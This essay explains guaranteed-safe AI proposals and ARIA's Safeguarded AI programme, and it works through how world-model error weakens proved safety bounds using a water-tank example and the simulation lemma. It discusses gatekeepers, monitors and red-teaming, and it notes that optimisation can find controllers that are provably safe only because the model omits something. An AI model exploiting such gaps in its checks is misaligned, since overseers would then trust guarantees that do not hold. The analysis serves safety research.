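# Quantifying world-model error in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

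## What a guaranteed-safe AI system is, and what its guarantee depends on

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about the harm they can cause. The guarantee may be a proof that a system never breaks a safety rule, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and described its common design. One member is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

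The proposals start from the concern that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to follow the example of bridge builders. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better structural theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

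A guaranteed-safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. The *verifier* is a program that proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or bounds how well it does so. Such a proof applies to the real world only to the extent that the world model is accurate, and it does not measure that accuracy.

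### A water tank

For example, an AI controller might manage a tank that fills from a pipe and drains through a valve. Once an hour, it reads the water level and sets the valve open or closed. The water starts at 5 units and must stay between 3 and 10, as in an example in *Modeling and Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems with Hybrid Active Objects* (2019). The other numbers are illustrative.

The engineers write a world model with three rules. The level rises by 1 unit an hour when the valve is closed. It falls by 1 unit an hour when the valve is open. Each time the controller tries to open the valve, the valve has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of sticking shut for good. Their safety specification requires the level to stay in range for 24 hours, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure.

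Suppose the controller opens the valve when the water reaches 8 and closes it when the water falls back to 5. The verifier works out that the level moves between 5 and 8, that the controller opens the valve four times in the day (at hours 3, 9, 15 and 21), and that the water can leave the safe range only if the valve sticks on one of those occasions. The chance of sticking is at most 1 in 100,000 each time, so the total for the day is at most 4 in 100,000. This figure is the *proved bound*, the probability of harm that the verifier certifies. It is within the limit, and the verifier obtained it without anyone observing the tank.

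### The formal definition

Appendix B of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the same design into symbols. A is the set of actions, O is the set of observations, and S is the set of possible world states. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X.

The AI system is a *policy*, π : (O × A)⋆ × O → Δ(A). It takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The tank controller needs the history because what it should do at level 6 depends on whether the water is rising or falling.

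The world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over the controller's next observation and the next state. If the set has one member, m is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set expresses *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty without an assigned probability. The tank model has a larger set because it allows every sticking probability up to 1 in 100,000, without ranking them.

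The safety specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M is the set of all world models. For the tank, ψ(π, m) can be the highest probability that model m allows for leaving the safe range under policy π.

The verifier is an algorithm V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It may return a range, such as 0 to 4 in 100,000. A GS AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. For the tank, that set is all values up to 1 in 10,000.

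None of the definition's four entries represents how the real tank behaves or the state in which it starts. Let w be an ideal model that matches the tank exactly. The people who live downhill care about ψ(π, w), but the verifier computes ψ(π, m), and nothing in Appendix B connects the two. If an engineer wrote a model in which water never rises above 8, the verifier would return a probability of harm of zero, and the system would satisfy the formal definition.

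The paper's informal definition connects the guarantee to reality by requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow more than reality can do (a sound over-approximation). The verifier cannot check this requirement, because its only inputs are the policy and the model. Dalrymple and colleagues permit a verifier that runs indefinitely and produces better and better estimates, but it always estimates ψ(π, m), so more computing time does not help it check the model against reality.

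The paper acknowledges this dependence. It answers the objection that the world may be too complex for any sufficiently accurate model by arguing that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down. This seems right and is probably the best argument for the design, because an inspector can read the rule about the valve and dispute it. The paper also argues that if AI systems can become able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker because a model inside a capable AI system need not be one that people can read, and the paper concedes that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in modelling human behaviour. Finally, it argues that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and gives a short formula for discounting the guarantee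 accordingly, though somebody still has to supply the number that goes into the formula.

### Six levels of world model

How much trust a world model deserves depends on its source. Dalrymple and colleagues sort the possible sources into six levels by how much safety each would grant "if successfully implemented".

At level 0 there is no world model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI system's training data and design, and the only basis for trusting the system is testing it directly. Those tests are informative as long as the system is used in conditions similar to those it was tested in.

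At level 1, the world model is a trained simulator whose workings no one can read. The reason to trust it is its record of correct predictions. But that record can't include new situations, where many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong.

Level 2 replaces the single simulator with a machine-learned generator of *probabilistic causal models*, which state which variables influence which others and how strongly. People can test whether the generator gives enough *credence* (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) to models that scientists have published. For example, a generator trained on data from water tanks should give substantial credence to the textbook equations for a tank. Trust at this level therefore depends on the scientific literature, and is weakest where the literature has no good model for comparison.

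At level 3, human domain experts have fully audited the causal models, whether or not a machine wrote them. Trust in the models depends on the experts' competence and attention.

A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics, meaning that it omits detail but includes every behaviour the laws allow. Trusting the model then depends on trusting those laws. The authors argue that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to present-day AI systems, but that the specification must keep the system inside those domains. They expect such models to require an immense amount of computation.

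Level 5, like level 0, has no world model, but at level 5 the specification must hold in every possible world. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on any assumptions about the world, but few useful claims can be proved this way. For example, a proof can show that the controller's program always sends the command "open" at a reading of 8, but not that the tank never overflows, because in some possible worlds the valve ignores the command.

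One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. That seems too high, since the tank model is hand-written and nobody derived its sticking probability from physics. Real installations also quickly become too complicated to model by hand. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*, judged this to be true of a working treatment system, so they learned its model from two long operating logs, one for training and one for testing. Trust in the result therefore depended on how well those logs represented the plant.

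### The ways a world model can be wrong

*Model error* is any difference between the world model and reality that could change whether harm occurs. Leaving the colour of the water out of a tank model is not a model error in this sense. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, similarly calls an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant comparison, such as which plans are feasible or which plan is safest.

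The simplest kind of model error is a wrong parameter, where the model has the right form but a wrong number. If the valve sticks once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100,000, the chance of trouble in a day is about 4 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the proved bound and forty times the limit.

If a model's structure is wrong, no choice of parameter values can fix it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has a good safety record among human drivers. The drivers later get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A model that treats the drivers' behaviour as fixed has no parameter values that are correct both before and after the change.

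A model can also omit a variable. Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which a proof that covers only the software does not represent.

A model with perfect laws can still make wrong predictions if its initial conditions are wrong. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans presumably depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply and that someone has to infer from observation.

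Lastly, people or planners may use a model outside its domain. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery robot that has learned its model mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot selects a rarely visited shortcut as the most rewarding route. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained none of the forklifts that use it. A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, and some outcomes look good only because the model is wrong. The rate of error in ordinary use can therefore understate the rate of error under optimisation.

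Some of these errors are easier to quantify than others. Engineers can estimate the probability that a valve sticks by opening valves and counting how many stick, but nobody has data on a variable that the model leaves out.

Errors in the proof are separate from errors in the world model. If the verifier counted three openings of the valve instead of four, its answer would be wrong about the model, whatever the tank did. This risk is comparatively easy to control, since a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof. Errors in the specification are also separate, though not entirely. The water could stay between 3 and 10 all day and be poisonous. The model and the proof may both be correct in that case, but the engineers have ruled out the wrong outcome. This error can still depend on the world model, because a specification can cover contamination only if the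 model has a variable for it.

The running program may also differ from the policy in the proof. Proofs about physical systems often use exact real numbers, which computers round. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that generates provably correct machine code from a verified model to close this gap. After an accident, it matters which part failed. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey against blaming a collision on the predictive model when the fault lay in the safety objective or in the step that turns a plan into commands.

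### Two uses of the term "world model"

Most people who build "world models" in 2026 are building something different from the world model in a guaranteed-safe AI proposal. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) criticizes the term for covering both a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully and a video model that draws beautiful but physically impossible flames. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the term often refers narrowly to a learned function that predicts the next state, together with a predictor of reward, as *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes. In robotics and video generation, it usually means a large neural network trained on recordings of the world.

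Some of these networks are already used for safety work. The self-driving car company Waymo built its Waymo World Model on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate realistic driving scenes, and it counts simulation among the three pillars of its approach to "demonstrably safe AI" (Waymo, 2026). A simulator of this type would be at level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

A learned simulator may predict better than a hand-written model, but an auditor cannot find its assumptions, which is a problem for GS AI. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside such models. Safety-critical failures and rare faults, which are the events a safety proof is about, may also never appear in a fixed training dataset, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical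 Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out.

Explicit models have their own limits, some of which Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) measured in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*. They had a language model write the rules of small simulated worlds as readable code. Their framework accepted a program only if it ran without error and kept certain declared conditions true. On three worlds whose correct rules they knew, the accepted code reproduced all 24 of the 20-step test runs exactly, while a language model that predicted each step directly completed none. When a weaker language model wrote the code, however, the same checks accepted every program, and none was fully correct. The checks establish that code respects the declared conditions but don't establish that it matches the world. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that verified code moves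 the gap between model and environment into the written rules and the translation of raw observations into symbols.

Delgrange proposes a middle way, in which an agent learns a world model that a verifier can analyse. The agent also keeps a running estimate of how far the model departs from the environment. So far this is a research agenda. Existing estimators of that error are conservative and often assume that the data do not shift or that the agent has already explored everything.

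### What the probability would be a probability of

Suppose an engineer inspects the tank model and puts the chance that it is wrong at 1%. The model's own figure for the valve, 1 in 100,000, is a frequency that could be checked by opening many such valves many times and counting how often they stick. The 1% is harder to interpret, because there is only one tank, and its true behaviour either lies within what the model allows or does not. The engineer might mean that one in a hundred models from the same workshop has later turned out to be wrong, or that the tank will depart from the model in one hour out of a hundred. The figure might also be a credence, which reports how confident the engineer feels. These quantities require different evidence and would combine with the proved bound in different ways, so anyone correcting the verifier's 4 in 100,000 for possible model error first has to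 decide which of them the 1% is.

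## The Safeguarded AI programme and the source of its safety number

ARIA launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 and backed it with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, became its first director and planned to turn the design in that paper into working systems.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, criticised two common ways of checking an AI model before release. Developers can ask it a fixed set of questions and count the unsafe answers, or they can ask skilled users to provoke the worst answers they can (red-teaming). Neither method gives much assurance about cases that nobody tried. Dalrymple preferred a guarantee that, for every starting condition C in an infinite family I, the probability that the AI system's behaviour becomes unsafe is at most p%. Such a guarantee covers conditions in the family that nobody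 would have thought to test. But people still have to define the family, and the guarantee covers nothing outside it.

### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple proposed a *gatekeeper*, a safeguard that lets an AI system operate only within limits that people have agreed on. To build it, developers make several copies of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and train each copy for a different job. One copy discusses risks and benefits with groups of stakeholders and uses the results to propose changes to the safety specification. Other copies propose changes to the world model based on published papers, measurements and conversations with scientists.

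Every proposed change enters a version control system, which keeps the history of each edit, and people review it there. For the water tank, one AI model might propose the limit of 1 in 10,000 after talking to the people who live downhill, and another might propose a sticking probability of 1 in 100,000 after reading the valve maker's test reports. Human reviewers would have to approve both numbers.

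Once the specification and the world model are approved, a training process similar to reinforcement learning produces the AI controller. A separate AI system, the verifier, searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification within the world model. If the verifier finds conditions in which the controller fails, developers can add them to the training data and retrain the controller. If it finds a proof, it produces a *proof certificate*, a file with enough detail for a simple, formally verified program to check the proof.

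Stakeholders then use the proved bound to decide whether to deploy the system. During operation, a runtime monitor compares new observations with the world model, and some designs add a backup controller that can take over.

Dalrymple limited the AI models that write the specification and the world model to roughly human ability, but he allowed the AI systems in the later steps to be far more capable than people. The difference makes sense because a checker can reject a false proof however clever its author is. Only human reviewers can catch a false statement about a valve, and they might miss one written by an AI model much cleverer than they are.

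### The 1 in 10,000 specification

As an example of a safety specification, Dalrymple wrote a limit on the harm that an AI controller causes compared with doing nothing. In slightly simplified notation:

P_ω( for some person v: Harmed(v) if the AI acts, and not Harmed(v) if the AI does nothing ) < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for one possible outcome of all the unknowns. In the tank example, ω determines on which attempts the valve sticks. The specification compares two runs of the world model with the same ω, one with the AI in control and one with the AI doing nothing. ω counts as a failure only if someone harmed in the first run is unharmed in the second, so a storm that floods the valley in both runs does not count against the AI.

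Whether a flood from a stuck valve counts depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means that the valve stays closed, the tank overflows soon after hour 5 without the AI's help, so a flood from a stuck valve never counts, and the controller meets the specification however often the valve sticks. If it means that the tank stays out of service with its inlet pipe shut, every flood counts.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an example of a limit that people might choose, and Dalrymple did not derive it from data. Both runs take place inside the world model, so the model has to be right about what happens with the AI in control and what would have happened without it. Operators can compare the first run with what the tank actually does, but they can never observe the second because the AI was in control.

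### Who vouches for the model

Dalrymple required teams of humans to audit the mathematical world models before these could "serve as a root of trust for the system's certification". In computer security, a root of trust is a component that the rest of the system relies on without checking it. He therefore wanted a modelling language that the auditors could read and a verifier could analyse.

No step of the workflow outputs a probability that the audited model is wrong. An audit ends with reviewers accepting or rejecting a change. The proof checker returns a yes-or-no result about the model. The monitor can raise an alarm, but only after deployment.

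Two parts of the plan come close to quantifying world-model error. Dalrymple wanted AI tools to help with Bayesian updating on measurements from working systems, so a tank model could contain a range of sticking probabilities, each weighted by the evidence, instead of a single limit. In a later revision of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), he added that AI systems might propose a probability distribution over whole models. These probabilities show how likely the listed models are relative to one another, but not how likely it is that the right model is missing from the list.

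ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a web page about the programme's tooling, lists 22 theory projects that share the task of defining languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA wanted these languages to let users "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. The languages would express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. An engineer unsure how often the valve sticks could then allow any sticking probability up to 1 in 1,000 and accept a weaker guarantee. The real valve is then less likely to fall outside the model, but someone still has to judge whether 1 in 1,000 is high enough.

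The missing number matters most when stakeholders decide whether to deploy. Dalrymple wanted them to use the proved bounds to make sure that expected benefits exceed expected risks. Stakeholders who take 1 in 10,000 as the whole risk are assuming that the model is certain to be right. Sensible stakeholders would allow for model error informally, but the thesis gives no procedure for doing so.

### Choosing domains that are easy to model

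Dalrymple's main protection against a bad world model was to choose domains where good ones are possible. He listed seven criteria for early applications, three of which directly concern model error. ARIA's call for application teams, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), repeated all seven.

A domain must be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail that any difficulty comes from the number of components or the amount of computation required. It must also be "predictable in principle", so that small errors in the starting conditions do not ruin the forecast. Operators must already have some way of predicting or controlling the system, so that a team can compare its new model with existing practice.

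Each criterion reduces one kind of model error. Where scientists agree, a model is less likely to have the wrong structure or omit an important variable. Good measurements reduce errors in parameters and initial conditions, and predictability limits the effect of the errors that remain. Balancing an electricity grid fits the criteria reasonably well because engineers know the physics and meter the power flows.

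Some of ARIA's other suggestions fit less well. The call listed weather prediction, the textbook example of sensitivity to initial conditions, and epidemiology, where the course of an outbreak depends on how people react to it. An epidemic model can fail in the same way as the model of drivers who changed their behaviour around self-driving cars.

The criteria make model error less likely but do not quantify it, and they limit what a successful demonstration would prove. Dalrymple hoped that early successes would convince scientists worldwide that quantitative guarantees are feasible, and that similar systems could eventually defend humanity against "rogue AIs". But successfully controlling a power grid, a domain chosen because people understand it well, is weak evidence that anyone could write an accurate model of a hostile AI system.

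### What the application teams did

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten application teams in a first phase. It funded nine, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA asked the teams to draft models and specifications by hand or find existing ones, starting with simple problems before moving to harder ones. It also asked them to find data and design sets of tests, called evaluation suites, for the predictive models and the controllers.

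Those suites were the programme's most direct way to measure model error. A team with a model of a grid and a year of meter readings can count how often the readings fall outside what the model allows. This gives an observed frequency, but it applies only to conditions like those of that year.

One of the teams, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains and is led by a start-up called HASH. According to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and "identified and validated the most promising applications". That validation concerned which uses of AI are worth pursuing, and the page gives no figure for how well the models predict deliveries or shortages. Although the interviews do not provide an error rate, they are still useful evidence about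 model error, because a warehouse manager may mention a variable that the modellers had left out.

For the second phase, ARIA had planned to spend about £8 million more on two to four of the application areas. It hoped an operator would be using one of the resulting products in daily work by 2028. That use would have produced a record of how often an approved world model failed to match events while an AI system was acting on it, which no audit can provide. ARIA cancelled the phase before it began, but let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few of them.

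### The change of course

The cancellation was part of a wider change that began with the programme's machine-learning work. In June 2025, the agency issued a call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2025), offering £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to train AI systems to write world models, reason about them, find proofs and produce controllers. Applicants had to propose a quantitative metric for each of these objectives, including world modelling, along with a baseline from existing tools.

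ARIA stopped the selection before making an award. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that most of the abilities the £18 million would pay for were likely to arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He wanted to widen the programme's toolkit instead. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect public-internet connections between critical systems, such as power grids and air traffic control.

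Dalrymple then moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, succeeded him. In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had moved to tooling. Besides a technical reason for the change, she gave a political one, which was that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

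In 2024, ARIA deliberately left verified software out of its call for applications. It considered the area highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, because the world model is "implicit in the specification logic", but thought the AI community already accepted that such work was possible and valuable. The new focus therefore moves the programme to a domain where the world model is a smaller problem. A proof about a program describes what code does on a processor, both of which people designed, whereas the tank's valve can corrode even if the world model leaves out corrosion.

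ARIA's call for cybersecurity teams, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending bits through wires. This excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, misconfigured systems, supply-chain tampering or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It warns that even within this scope, the specification may be incomplete, the threat model (the list of things an attacker can do) may omit real attacks, and parts of the system that the proof takes for granted may fail.

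One of ARIA's suggested projects, a control program for a private network, illustrates these assumptions. The program would come with a proof that only authorised devices can learn about and reach each resource. The proof would assume that the encrypted tunnels between devices work and that whoever issues device identities does so correctly. An attacker who obtained a genuine identity by deceiving the issuer would get into the network even though the theorem remained true.

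ARIA planned to hire an independent red team to look for such failures. The funded projects work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for the red team to attack it, and one week to study the results. Red-teaming is sensible here because attackers can try things that the proof assumed would not happen. However, Dalrymple criticised the method in 2024 for giving little assurance beyond what the attackers tried. Each cycle ends with a report on the attacks, including any that succeeded. ARIA judges a project partly on how clearly its team states the remaining assumptions, but does not ask for the probability that one of them is false.

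ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

Ammann suggests a more modest kind of verification for scientific models, such as those of climate, epidemics or economies. The evidence in these fields is mixed and the causes are uncertain, so she writes that verification may have to shift its target "from correctness to consistency". The thesis doesn't define consistency, but it plausibly means that a model's parts do not contradict one another or the data. Two epidemic models could both pass such a check even if one predicted a peak twice as high as the other. The check would catch some mistakes, but it could not support a claim that the probability of harm is below 1 in 10,000. Ammann's aim in these fields is to improve science and decisions, not to certify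 autonomous systems.

### Where doubt remains when proofs are cheap

Formal proofs used to take so much work that few people wrote them. According to ARIA's cybersecurity call, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI has quickly reduced that work. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, which ARIA also cites, off-the-shelf language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27% of those in Lean, a general proof assistant.

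In the second thesis, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust in safety proofs concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. Suppose an engineer sees a 2% chance of a mistake in a hand-written proof about the tank and a 1% chance of a mistake in the tank model, so the model accounts for a third of the engineer's doubt. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all of the 2%. The total falls from about 3% to about 1%, but almost all of the remaining doubt is about the model, and a better proof cannot reduce that doubt.

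The 2025 benchmark is good evidence that AI is making it easier to prove things about programs, but it is not evidence about world models, because every task came with its specification already written. Pure mathematics does not need a world model. Anyone who trusts the proof checker only has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, and the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. The corresponding statement about the tank contains the entire world model, so confirming it requires checking that model against the physical tank.

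Making proofs easier to produce may increase model error if AI agents produce verified systems faster than people can audit the assumptions behind them. Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team audit the work of many agents by drawing attention to hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Those tools would also use AI, and her open questions include how far the programme's approach depends on AI systems being reliable and well aligned.

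ARIA expects AI systems to find flaws in proof checkers, and invites teams to verify the checkers themselves. Powerful proof search can exploit flaws in world models too. A training process that keeps adjusting a controller until a proof goes through may settle on one that is provably safe only because the model leaves something out. People can prove that a checker is correct because its correct behaviour has a mathematical definition, but a real tank's behaviour has no such definition, so engineers have to measure it or rely on someone's judgement.

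## How model error changes the guaranteed probability

In a footnote, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) gives a formula for how much confidence to place in a proof when the world model may be wrong. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy meets its safety specification for n steps, and the developers have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. They should then believe that the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

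At each step, the model is right with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is right at all n steps, the proof covers everything that happens, so the policy stays safe. The water tank's controller acts once an hour, so n is 24 for a day. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a proof that the tank never leaves its safe range becomes a guarantee that it stays in that range all day with probability at least 0.999²⁴, or about 97.6%.

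Many AI systems act much faster than that. A system that takes one action per second takes 86,400 a day. If ε is one in a million, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.917, which leaves about 8% of the probability unguaranteed. To keep the unguaranteed part below 1 in 10,000, the example limit in ARIA's programme, ε must be no more than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. That rate, roughly one error in 27 years of continuous operation, leaves no allowance for failures that the model itself predicts.

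The probability left unguaranteed for a system that acts once a second is:

| ε per step | One hour | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.4% | 8% | nearly 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0004% | 0.009% | 3% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0000004% | 0.000009% | 0.003% |

These are the part of the probability that the proof does not cover. They are not probabilities of harm, because a model can be wrong without anyone getting hurt.

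One response is to make n smaller. Nora Ammann, replying to critics in *in response to critiques of guaranteed safe ai*, suggests verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. In one design she describes, the verifier only has to show, over at least two time steps, that a backup controller could still return the system to safety. But shorter proofs alone do not reduce the risk over a whole day. Twenty-four hourly proofs from the same model, each with a guaranteed probability of (1 − ε)³⁶⁰⁰, multiply to the same 0.917 as before. Any improvement has to come from engineers measuring the real state of the system, correcting the model or stopping the system between proofs.

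### When the formula holds

The formula does not require errors at different steps to be independent. The probability that the model is right at all n steps equals the probability that it is right at step 1, times the probability that it is right at step 2 given that it was right at step 1, and so on. If each of these factors is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. So ε must be an upper bound on the probability of an error at each step, given no earlier errors.

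The footnote does not say whether ε is conditional in this way. Suppose a crew will shut the tank's drain for one hour of a ten-hour shift, with each hour equally likely, and the model leaves the crew out. The model then has a 10% chance of being wrong in each hour. Since 0.9¹⁰ is about 35%, the formula would give at least a 35% chance of a shift without an error, but an error is certain. If the developers know only the overall probability of error at each step, the strongest guarantee they can give is 1 − nε, which subtracts the sum of those probabilities from 1. Here that is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, the correct answer. The two formulas give similar results when nε is small. In the one-action-per-second example, using 1 − nε raises the unguaranteed part only from 8.3% to 8.6%.

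Errors can also occur all together. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the installers fitted a different make of valve from the one in the maker's test reports. The model would then be wrong every time the controller opens the valve; otherwise, it would never be wrong in this way. The probability that the model is right throughout is therefore 99% for a day or a year, regardless of n. Putting ε = 1% into the formula gives 0.99²⁴, or 79%, for one day. This is still a valid lower limit, but it is well below 99% because the formula counts the same possible error 24 times.

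Many serious model errors, such as a wrong structure or a missing variable, usually persist rather than arising afresh at each step. In such cases, (1 − ε)ⁿ makes long periods of operation look worse than they are because it treats errors at different steps as independent. But the chance of error can also grow over time. A valve that corrodes a little each time it opens becomes more likely to depart from the model as the day goes on, so an ε that was correct in the morning may be too low by the evening.

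### A belief or a distance

"Wrong at a step" has a clear meaning when a model specifies which outcomes are possible. If the model predicts that the water rises by exactly 1 unit an hour and it rises by 2, the model was wrong in that hour. ε can then be someone's credence that the model will be wrong in at least one hour.

A model that gives probabilities is harder to prove wrong. If the valve sticks on its first attempt, the model's figure of 1 in 100,000 could still be right. For such models, the usual measure of error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its real probability. If the valve's real probability of sticking is 1 in 1,000, the distance for each attempt is 1/1,000 − 1/100,000 = 0.00099.

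This distance, written δ here, is a fact about the valve and the model, even if nobody knows its value. A credence is a person's degree of belief, so it can change when she reads a new test report even though the valve stays the same. The footnote's phrase "reason to believe" suggests a credence, but a theorem about δ gives the same expression.

### The simulation lemma

The theorem, known as the *simulation lemma*, limits how far a policy's results in a model can differ from its results in the real environment. According to Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on how a learning agent should explore.

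A version for the probability of harm follows from coupling, a technique that treats the model and the world as running side by side with linked random draws. For example, imagine that the same controller runs a real tank and a model tank, both starting at 5 units. While the two tanks have the same history, the controller takes the same action in both. If the distributions over what happens next are never more than δ apart, they share at least 1 − δ of their probability. The random draws can therefore be linked so that both tanks do the same thing next with probability at least 1 − δ, while each tank still follows its correct distribution.

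After n steps, the tanks have stayed together with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. The real tank can leave its safe range only if the model tank does too, or if the two have separated. If p is the proved bound, then

P(harm in the world) ≤ p + 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ p + nδ

For the valve that really sticks once in 1,000 attempts, δ is 0.00099 at the four openings and zero in every other hour. Adding 4 × 0.00099 to the proved bound of 4 in 100,000 gives 4 in 1,000, which is almost exactly the true risk. An engineer who knew only that δ was at most 0.00099 in every hour would have to add 0.00099 for all 24 hours, and would get about 24 in 1,000, roughly six times the true risk.

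Lobel and Parr obtained their version by tracking the shared probability in this way. Older proofs add a new error at every step, so the total probability they count as wrong can exceed 1. Lobel and Parr also show, with a two-state example, that their bound cannot be improved in general. In one environment the agent stays in the good state forever, and in the other it has a small chance at each step of falling into the bad state and never leaving. The sticking valve has the same structure, so the bound fits it closely. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that progress has to come from training simulators differently, because a better analysis of the same error will not help.

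*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a closely related theorem from formal verification. If the individual steps of two random systems match to within a tolerance ε, the probability of meeting any requirement with a deadline of k steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. "Stay between 3 and 10 for 24 hours" is a requirement of this kind. Abate later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

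Bian and Abate also interpret such a distance in terms of how well an observer can tell the two systems apart. A fair coin toss selects one of the systems, and the observer sees one record of its behaviour. If the distance between the possible records is 8%, the best possible observer identifies the system correctly 54% of the time. An error far too large for a guarantee of 1 in 10,000 can therefore be almost undetectable in one day's log.

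These theorems depend on how "matching to within ε" is defined and on the deadline. Bian and Abate warn that a simpler definition, which other researchers have used, is too weak. Under it, the error in the probability of reaching a given state can go to 1 within two steps, however small ε is. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives an example with no deadline in which a state that can reach a goal counts as close to one that never can, so their probabilities of eventually reaching it differ by more than the tolerance. Similarly, a valve that sticks once in a billion attempts will eventually stick if the controller keeps opening it, but a model that leaves out sticking predicts that it never will.

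Total variation distance can also be too strict. If a model predicts a water level of exactly 6.00 and the water reaches 6.01, people downhill would not notice the difference. But the distance is 1, the largest possible value, so the lemma guarantees nothing. A model that allows a range of levels avoids this problem.

The guarantee depends on where engineers measure δ as well as on its size. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average distance over the states and actions that the policy meets when it runs in the model. An average over other states does not limit the error for that policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for models learned from data, with one term for the model's error under the policy that collected the data and another for how far the new policy departs from the old one.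 If a model is trained on logs from human operators, a controller that behaves very differently from them therefore gets a weak guarantee, even if the model predicts those logs perfectly.

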